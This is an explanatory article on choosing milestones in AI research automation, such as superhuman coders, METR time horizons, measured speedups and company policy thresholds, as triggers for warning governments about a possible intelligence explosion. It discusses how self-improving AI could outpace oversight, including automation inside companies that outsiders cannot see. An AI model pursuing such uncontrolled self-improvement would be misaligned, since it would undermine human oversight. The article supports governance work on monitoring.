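# Choosing AI research automation milestones as government warning triggers

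## AI that does AI research, and what a warning trigger is

AI research automation means AI systems doing work in AI research and development (R&D) that people used to do. In 2026 the leading AI companies use their own systems to write most of their code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose them. This work produces better AI, which can then take over more of the work, so some researchers expect AI progress to accelerate sharply, possibly within a few years. A government would want to know before that happened, and a warning trigger is one way to make sure it is told. A warning trigger is an observable milestone in AI research automation, chosen in advance, and someone must alert a government when it is crossed. There is no settled choice of milestone, and most of the candidates come from forecasts, company policies and research papers rather than government rules.

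### What AI research consists of

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. It is too coarse for AI research. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an AI engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks grouped into six phases of the research cycle. Envisioning's glossary entry on the scheme, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

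Suppose a team wonders whether a new way of filtering its training text would make a model better at mathematics. The team first picks that question over others that compete for the same computing time (decide). It then plans a comparison that would answer the question, such as one between two small models that differ only in their training text (design). Next, it writes the filter and the training code (build), starts the training and keeps it working (run), works out whether the difference in scores means anything (analyze), and tells colleagues, who choose their own next questions partly based on the result (communicate). Epoch AI divides each phase further. For instance, "run" includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that delivers finished models to users stable.

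AI does more of the work in some of these phases than in others. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. These tasks make up much of the build and run phases. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so they do most of the decide phase and make the final judgment in the analyze phase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly divides the company's own work into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) and research.

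The phases do not divide cleanly between AI and people, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some situations AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, a skill used in the decide phase. It also cites an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat laxer than in the main program. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, so the build and run phases still need people too.

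The order in which phases are automated matters because some take longer than others. Researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. Hypotheses came quickly and implementation took much longer, but they considered both crucial. Automating the building and running of experiments therefore frees a great deal of time but doesn't determine how to use it.

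Epoch AI rates how far each task has been automated on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything; at 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves; at 5, AI works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like the human workflow, in which case a list of human tasks would miss that progress.

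### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at R&D, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better AI systems. Other technologies have similar loops (better chips run better chip-design software), but people have done most of the work in them. AI would do a growing share of the work in this one.

Much of the concern comes from how large such a workforce could be. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A token is the fragment of text a language model produces at each step. On a research benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens for a run of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, 10¹³ tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues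 say the figure could be ten times higher or lower. It assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than present ones, so it describes what might follow full automation, not the situation in 2026.

Several things can slow the loop. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a million researchers will duplicate one another's efforts. Experiments need computing power and data, whose supply may not keep up. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest, and some processes take a long time, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether each improvement in AI adds research labor faster than these frictions cancel it out. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it is indirect. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research center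 at Georgetown University, describes how experts at a workshop disagreed about how far the automation would go.

If the feedback loop is strong enough, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The related term "recursive self-improvement" is often used loosely, but the AI Security Institute reserves it for the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. Epoch AI points out that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, driven by the help AI gives human researchers.

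Most of the discussion concerns software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods, because each round of improvement can be faster in software than in hardware. A company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas a better chip design requires manufacturing and construction that typically take years. Software progress is slower when it depends on training a new model from scratch, but developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly through further training, and more efficient methods shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

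### The parts of a warning trigger

Nobody could act on a trigger such as "warn the government when AI does most of the research" because it doesn't specify the quantity to measure, the measuring method, the baseline, the threshold or who in the government should receive the warning.

A warning trigger needs a quantity to measure and a threshold, the value at which the alert goes out. Similar-sounding quantities can give opposite answers about whether the threshold has been reached. Chan and colleagues report, from Anthropic's figures, that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A 50% threshold would have been reached on the first measure but not on the second.

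A baseline is what a quantity is compared with. For a speed, the baseline is a period. "Twice as fast" is unclear without a reference year, because if progress had already sped up by that year, the phrase would describe a higher speed. For a share, the baseline is the total work being counted. Cheap AI labor might lead a company to run thousands of small experiments it would previously have skipped, which would raise AI's share of the work even if the staff did as much as before.

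The measuring method specifies who does the measuring and what data they use. Epoch AI suggests surveying researchers about how much AI helps them on each task, or sorting the logs of a company's internal AI use by type of work. There is no reason to expect the two methods to agree, and a company and an outside auditor might get different numbers from the same logs.

The last part is the recipient, the public body that must get the alert. It needs stating because the relevant facts may not be public. Companies first use their most capable research systems in internal deployment, that is, inside the company and often before any release, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could take place there without anyone outside seeing it.

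A hypothetical trigger with all the parts in place could require a company to notify the AI Security Institute within a week once AI systems complete half of its R&D work with only high-level supervision. An outside auditor would calculate that share from company logs, using the mix of tasks the company's staff did in March 2026 as the standard.

The response is what the institute or the government does after receiving that notice, and it is a separate decision from the choice of trigger. Chan and colleagues list several measures for governments to consider, including requiring better monitoring of automated research, limiting how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and developing ways to pause particular workloads in data centers. A government could attach any of these to the invented trigger, or attach none and wait for more evidence. The two decisions still affect each other,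 because a mistaken alert does much more harm if it stops a company's research than if it leads to a meeting.

Lead time is the time between a trigger being crossed and the acceleration it should warn of. If the trigger is crossed in January and progress speeds up in June, the lead time is five months. A precursor is a sign that appears before AI progress speeds up, such as a capability or a pattern of use. One possible precursor is an increase in an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An outcome indicator measures the speedup itself or its effects, so it is available only once they have begun. One example would be models improving as much in five weeks as they had in the whole previous year.

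A warning trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a warning that isn't followed by rapid acceleration. In the invented example, AI might pass the 50% mark while progress continues at its old rate because a chip shortage is holding up all the experiments. In a missed warning, rapid acceleration begins with no warning, or with one that comes too late to use, as when the figures reach the government in a quarterly filing six weeks after the acceleration began.

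### No agreed signals

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, announced a project on the governance of self-improving AI with an initial grant of $875,000. The institute's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. The institute also expects self-improvement to arrive through many compounding advances rather than one breakthrough, so any threshold would have to be set at a chosen point in a gradual process. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the project's director, addresses the prior question of how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

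A month later, Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also left the matter open. They want governments to consider requiring standardized reports on the extent of automation and the pace of AI progress, because existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or name no indicators. They suggest that the strongest requirements fall on companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI R&D capability or exceed "some meaningful threshold" of it, but they leave policymakers to set that threshold. They also concede that future work is needed to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure it, so there is no agreed point at which one starts.

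As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a trigger tied to AI research automation. The closest things are proposals, which tend to specify the response in more detail than the evidence that would trigger it. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported that the US congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Proposals for emergency powers over AI, including shutdowns, followed in California and Congress in November. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, Bureau of AI objected that these proposals assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe but leave the triggers undefined. None of them was law when the commentary appeared. On November 30 the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), set out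 four guardrails for an international agreement and warned of a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction, but gave no measurement for that point. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards, which could be more specific, before the next G20 meeting.

The main candidates for a trigger, and the position that rejects them all for the present, are these:

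- Warn at the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers.
- Warn when research has sped up by a set amount, measured either as labor acceleration (how many times faster researchers would have to work to match what they do with AI help) or as a progress multiple (how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated baseline period).
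- Warn when AI can carry a whole research project from the question to the result.
- Warn when the amount of AI labor at work inside the labs, or its share of the research done there, passes a set level.
- Warn on a composite indicator, which combines several measures by a rule or by judgment, instead of a bright line, a single threshold that triggers the warning by itself.
- Fix no milestone now.

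## Triggering on superhuman coding agents

The case for a coding trigger is that it would warn a government while people still handled the rest of AI research. Coding is the first large part of that research that AI systems have taken over. Outsiders can also test coding more easily than the other parts, because they can give a model a programming task, run the code it writes and see whether it works.

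Developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as picking a new research direction. Coding will therefore probably stay ahead of other research skills. That lead could last for years, in which case a coding trigger would produce a false alarm.

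### The definition in *AI 2027*

The term "superhuman coder" comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. Under the definition in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of the system for each of its human research engineers, and each copy finishes the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The copies must also handle tasks in any human researcher's specialty. Coding includes programming experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first.

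For a company with 500 research engineers, the definition requires 15,000 copies of the agent. Each copy would work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, so together they could do as much coding as 450,000 such engineers, using a twentieth of the company's computing budget.

The group wanted a fixed milestone to put dates on and was not proposing a government trigger. A government that borrowed the definition would find it harder to check than coding ability in general. An outsider can test whether a model completes a task, but would have to get the number of engineers, the computing budget and the speed of the best engineer from the company.

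In the group's forecasts, a "superhuman AI researcher" comes after the superhuman coder. It arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, a trigger that required every part of the coder definition to be met could leave little time before the next milestone.

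### How METR measures coding ability

The best-known outside measure of coding ability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses expert estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. In simplified form the curve is

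P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, measured by how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so this is not how long GPT-5 could work alone. Its chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an engineer who already knew the code would often be faster. A long time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of a superhuman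 coder than it may sound, because a superhuman coder is measured against the company's best engineer and the time horizon leaves out cost.

Time horizons used to double about every seven months, a little over a threefold rise each year. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her coding forecasts much too conservative because one estimate had already reached about 12 hours. A government that set a threshold by extending an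 old trend might see models pass it before the rule took effect.

The newest scores are also the least precise. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and The Decoder gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans about 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at the recent rate. METR said the result was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

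To score a model, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the hardest tasks in the suite took people about 30 hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had already solved some of them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved that model's score from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs.

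METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models were rising fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that success on checkable tasks was still growing exponentially, but that the models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

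Two reanalyses suggest which parts of the measure a trigger could rely on. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. A threshold in hours is therefore less secure than the trend line suggests. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks, difficulty barely changed between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes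 to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a trigger such as "ten times the horizon of last year's model" has no constant meaning.

### Coding inside Anthropic

Company data can show whether coding ability has changed the way people work. Anthropic's figure of over 80% for AI's share of its code counts only merged lines, meaning those accepted into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic says its leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The share doesn't measure how much direction the AI needed. And once AI writes nearly all the code, the share can hardly rise further, however much the systems improve.

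The amount of code has no such upper limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. In late 2025, many of its staff thought Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote worse code than people, but by 2026 they considered the two roughly equal.

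Anthropic's most controlled evidence is a test that it repeats with every new model. It gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves and does not carry over to real training runs. The comparison between models is still sound, because they all start from the same program. The test covers a narrow kind of coding, in which someone else has set the goal and success is measured by running time.

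### What faster coding does to research

The time spent on other work limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten hours, five of them coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes half an hour and the project takes 5.5 hours, which makes it about 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take five hours, so the speedup can't exceed twofold. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

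| Coding's share of the work | Coding 5 times faster | 10 times faster | 30 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.41 | 5.00 |

Once coding is several times faster, its share of AI research matters far more than its speed. On these figures, a superhuman coder alone would not produce an intelligence explosion unless coding made up nearly all of AI research. Both leading companies describe this effect in their own work. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states more generally that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

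The arithmetic assumes, however, that researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that Anthropic's numbers are inconsistent with this. If the proportions were fixed and coding began as half the work, even instant coding would at most double everything people produce, including code. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code. Either researchers can partly substitute extra code for other work, for example by running ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

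Kwa first assumes that the new code is as good as the old. In his simplest model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This is a labor acceleration, and progress would speed up by less because research also needs computing power.

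Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work, and the estimated overall gain barely changed. Suppose code replaces other work poorly and coding has become 23 times faster. If researchers produce only eight times as much code, they must have cut coding from half their time to about 17%. Their time for everything else has then risen from 50% to 83%, which makes up for the lower value of the extra code, and the overall gain is still about 2.7. An outsider who knows how much code researchers write can therefore estimate the gain without knowing exactly how fast the AI codes. After allowing for some lower-value code, Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above two.

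Several of Kwa's colleagues disagree, mostly about whether the eightfold rise is real. AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers produced between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's rise to about 4.4-fold, and the simple model then gives a labor acceleration of 2.1. Nate Rush, also of METR, suggested that AI code might be one and a half times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly two and a half times as much useful code and a labor acceleration of about 1.6. Other critics pointed out that much of the new code goes into products such as coding assistants, which earn money without advancing research, and that staff may write more code because managers notice how much they produce.

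Kwa has a good answer to the objection that AI writes longer code. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person began climbing from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight, so longer code can't explain much of that rise. His answer on usefulness is weaker, because people who can produce code easily are tempted to write things they would once have skipped, and his model assumes that they divide their time sensibly. The eightfold figure is consistent with researchers being anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.8 times as productive, so a trigger on code output can't yet show whether their productivity has doubled. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers' hours have shifted between coding and other work.

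### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Outside tests have their own weakness, because code can pass an automatic check and still be unfit for use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and checks its fix with the project's own tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers of three such projects review 296 AI-written fixes, and they would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, according to The Decoder. METR also had maintainers judge human-written fixes and corrected for how often they rejected those. According to daily.dev's summary, maintainers rejected AI-written fixes because they were badly written, broke unrelated code, or failed to solve the problem.

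The study covers agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, which are old by now. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the code after hearing the objections, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the agents can do. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests taken from real projects sometimes reject solutions that work, because the tests were written to check one particular change.

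Records of everyday use show a similar gap. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, for the same models, time horizons at 80% success extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its staff's real tasks, and 41 times as long as those Google reported. These multiples are rough, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into time horizons, and some staff tasks may be impossible for anyone. But OpenAI also reports weaker results on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. A trigger based on benchmark scores alone would probably fire well before AI could do the same work inside a company.

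### Specifying a coding trigger

METR uses its task suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which requires both tasks the model can complete and tasks it can't, so the suite stops working when it has too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. A warning trigger doesn't require estimating the horizon. If a government decides to act when AI completes half of the research coding tasks that take an expert a month, the evaluator needs only month-long tasks and can measure the success rate on them. A model that completes 95% of them has met the threshold, and the evaluator doesn't have to determine how far the model exceeds it. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Paying for one human attempt at each task would cost about $800,000, based on Lee's calculation of $8,000 per attempt.

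Finding people to make those attempts would be harder than paying them. An evaluator could instead draw tasks from research code that the company's engineers recently finished. Each task would then come with a human solution and some record of how long it took. The evaluator, not the company, would choose the sample, and the company would have to keep that code out of the model's training data.

Reviewers should decide what counts as success without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Including human-written code would show how often they reject good work. Letting the AI revise its code once after receiving comments would remove the handicap it had in METR's study.

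The rule also has to specify what happens when the margin of error includes the threshold. If a government had set its threshold at a 40-hour horizon in the spring of 2026, this would have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, whose interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. Triggering when the upper end crosses the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms than waiting for the lower end to cross. If the test can't produce a usable estimate, the evaluator could notify the government and have a fixed time, perhaps two months, to build a better one. That way, a benchmark that had run out of hard tasks would lead to a new test and wouldn't be mistaken for a crossing or an all-clear.

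Speed and cost need thresholds too, and the figures in *AI 2027* are probably too demanding for a warning. If coding is half the work of AI research, making it ten times faster speeds up the research 1.8-fold, and making it 30 times faster raises that only to about 1.9. A government that waited for 30 would lose time and learn little. A threshold of five or ten times the speed of the company's best engineer, at no greater cost per finished task, would capture most of the direct effect on research speed.

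Code share and line counts fit better as reasons to run the test than as thresholds. If a regulator wanted to track the amount of coding, hours of work would be a better unit than lines. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each of about 7,500 code contributions would take, and used the median estimate for each. The estimates could be wrong, but padding a program with extra lines would be less likely to inflate total hours than total lines.

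The test would also have to cover models that only the company's own staff can use. METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, and each evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The company would therefore need to give the evaluator access when internal deployment begins, and the result would need a deadline.

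## Triggering on a measured speedup of research

A coding test can miss an acceleration that begins elsewhere. If AI got no better at programming but much better at choosing experiments, AI progress could double in speed while coding scores hardly changed. A government could instead set its trigger on the speedup itself and warn when AI progress reached, say, twice its old rate, whatever kind of AI was responsible. This would directly measure the acceleration people fear, whereas faster coding may do little to speed up research. It would also catch a company that automated its research in a way nobody had thought to test for.

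"Twice as fast" can refer to several quantities, and measuring them gives very different numbers for the same company at about the same time.

### Four kinds of speedup

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much. The eightfold rise in its engineers' code dates from the following quarter. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was worth as much to the company as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast, but warned that his confidence was low.

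All of these numbers could be right, because they measure different things:

| Quantity | What it compares | Estimate for Anthropic, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | Code merged per engineer per day, against 2024 | 8 |
| Self-reported productivity | What staff think they produce with AI and without it | 4 |
| Labor acceleration | How fast staff without AI would have to work to match staff with it | about 1.55 |
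| Progress multiple | How fast AI capabilities improve, against a baseline | about 1.2 |

The 1.2 comes from putting 1.55 into Greenblatt's formula for turning labor acceleration into progress, and it counts only the contribution of AI help.

Output per person is the easiest of these to measure, but it covers only one product of research and can rise for reasons other than AI. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The company also had far more computing power than in 2025, which allows more experiments with or without AI. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than counts like these.

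Self-reported productivity covers all of a person's work, but people have to imagine a week without AI, and they can easily overstate the gain by counting work they would never have done by hand. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on thinking and meetings and 20 hours directing AI agents, which produce code and charts that would take 140 hours by hand. The same work would take 160 hours without AI, so the researcher reports a fourfold gain. But nobody would have spent 140 hours on the code and charts. If the parts that mattered would have taken 40 hours, the week's useful work would have taken 60 hours without AI, and the gain is 1.5-fold.

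Anthropic gives an example of such work from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years, and the company would not have done the work without AI. The March poll tried to exclude cases like this by asking only about projects people would have pursued anyway. Anthropic suspects that many respondents did not think hard about the distinction, and expects that the true gain was somewhat below fourfold.

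Labor acceleration avoids the problem because it covers everything staff do, including thinking and meetings, and counts AI's help only by its value to the company. A given labor acceleration is worth more than the same multiple of staff. If a project has ten steps and each depends on the one before, doubling everyone's speed halves the time it takes, but doubling the number of people may barely shorten it. Greenblatt calls the gain from extra staff "parallel labor acceleration". A government that asked companies for their "productivity gain from AI" could receive any of these numbers.

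The progress multiple is usually even lower, because experiments also need computing power and some of AI's progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Greenblatt puts both of those limits into a simple formula:

progress multiple = 2/3 × L^0.55 × C^0.45 + 1/3

L is the labor acceleration, and C is the multiple by which computing power for experiments has grown. The fractions reflect his view that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. If L and C both doubled, work on algorithms would go twice as fast. If only L rises, the shortage of computing power limits the speedup. With C fixed at 1, a labor acceleration of 4 makes work on algorithms a little over twice as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall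 progress takes a labor acceleration of about 5.3.

Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as requiring about 8. His formula is a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants, and small changes in the constants change the result a lot. Lowering the exponent on labor from 0.55 to 0.44 is enough to raise his figure from 5.3 to 8.

Anthropic's figure is far higher. In its system card for Mythos Preview, which Greenblatt quotes, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift is the fourfold gain from the staff poll, the required uplift is about 40-fold. Greenblatt's formula gives that result if the exponent on labor is about 0.25, which would mean that extra labor achieves very little without extra chips. He considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7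 somewhat plausible, and those two values give required uplifts of 21-fold and 3.7-fold respectively. Anthropic could instead be assuming that better algorithms contribute only about 15% of progress, rather than two thirds. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its model or let outsiders review it.

Part of the gap may come from what "uplift" means. If the true labor acceleration was 1.55, ten times that is 15.5, which is toward the pessimistic end of Greenblatt's range. He accepts that Anthropic may only have meant that progress would double once answers to its survey reached 40. That reading would explain much of the disagreement, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that the survey answers were only somewhat too high.

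The shape of the formula is uncertain too. Labor and computing power may be poor substitutes for each other. If so, each further increase in labor adds less than the last, and the speed of progress might never double without more chips. Greenblatt thinks his version is roughly right for increases below about 30-fold. For now, a government that sets a threshold in labor acceleration can't assume it knows the matching speed of progress, because a doubling of that speed might correspond to a labor acceleration of 4 or of 20.

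Better measurements of labor acceleration would still be very useful. Greenblatt wrote that proof of a fourfold labor acceleration would shorten his median forecast for the automation of coding from four years to about 1.3.

### Thresholds in company policies

Two of the leading companies have included speedups in their safety policies, with different numbers and baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to a "2024 baseline". It reaches the Critical level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from the company's o1 model to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024",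 "sustainably for several months".

Giving every researcher an assistant amounts to adding staff, so High is roughly a threshold for parallel labor acceleration, while the fivefold pace under Critical is a progress multiple. However, OpenAI has not used a speedup to judge High. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five skill tests, including making a small training run faster and finding 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments. Astra solved 78% of the bugs, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High, and the company concluded that the model had not reached that level.

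Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, so the two statements are compatible. But the definition of High concerns how much more OpenAI's researchers get done than in 2024, and the five tests do not measure that.

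*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that the fivefold line comes too late. If "several months" means six, the company would have made 2.5 years of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the condition (the post estimates roughly three years). OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to decide when two advances are equivalent. And self-improvement was the only risk category that no outside group evaluated for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. These are good objections. The post proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. That trigger would be more concrete, but a time horizon measures skill, so it would miss progress that had sped up for other reasons.

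OpenAI was still judging models against these levels in September 2026. The levels may not last, because the company had announced a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

Anthropic chose a lower multiple and a longer baseline. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' speed makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview used the more demanding reading, overall progress, and found that the model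 fell well short. Anthropic's 2025 policy also had a lower threshold that involved no speedup, for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework describes the risk from "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this phrase, which specifies neither the size of the speedup nor the baseline period for measuring it.

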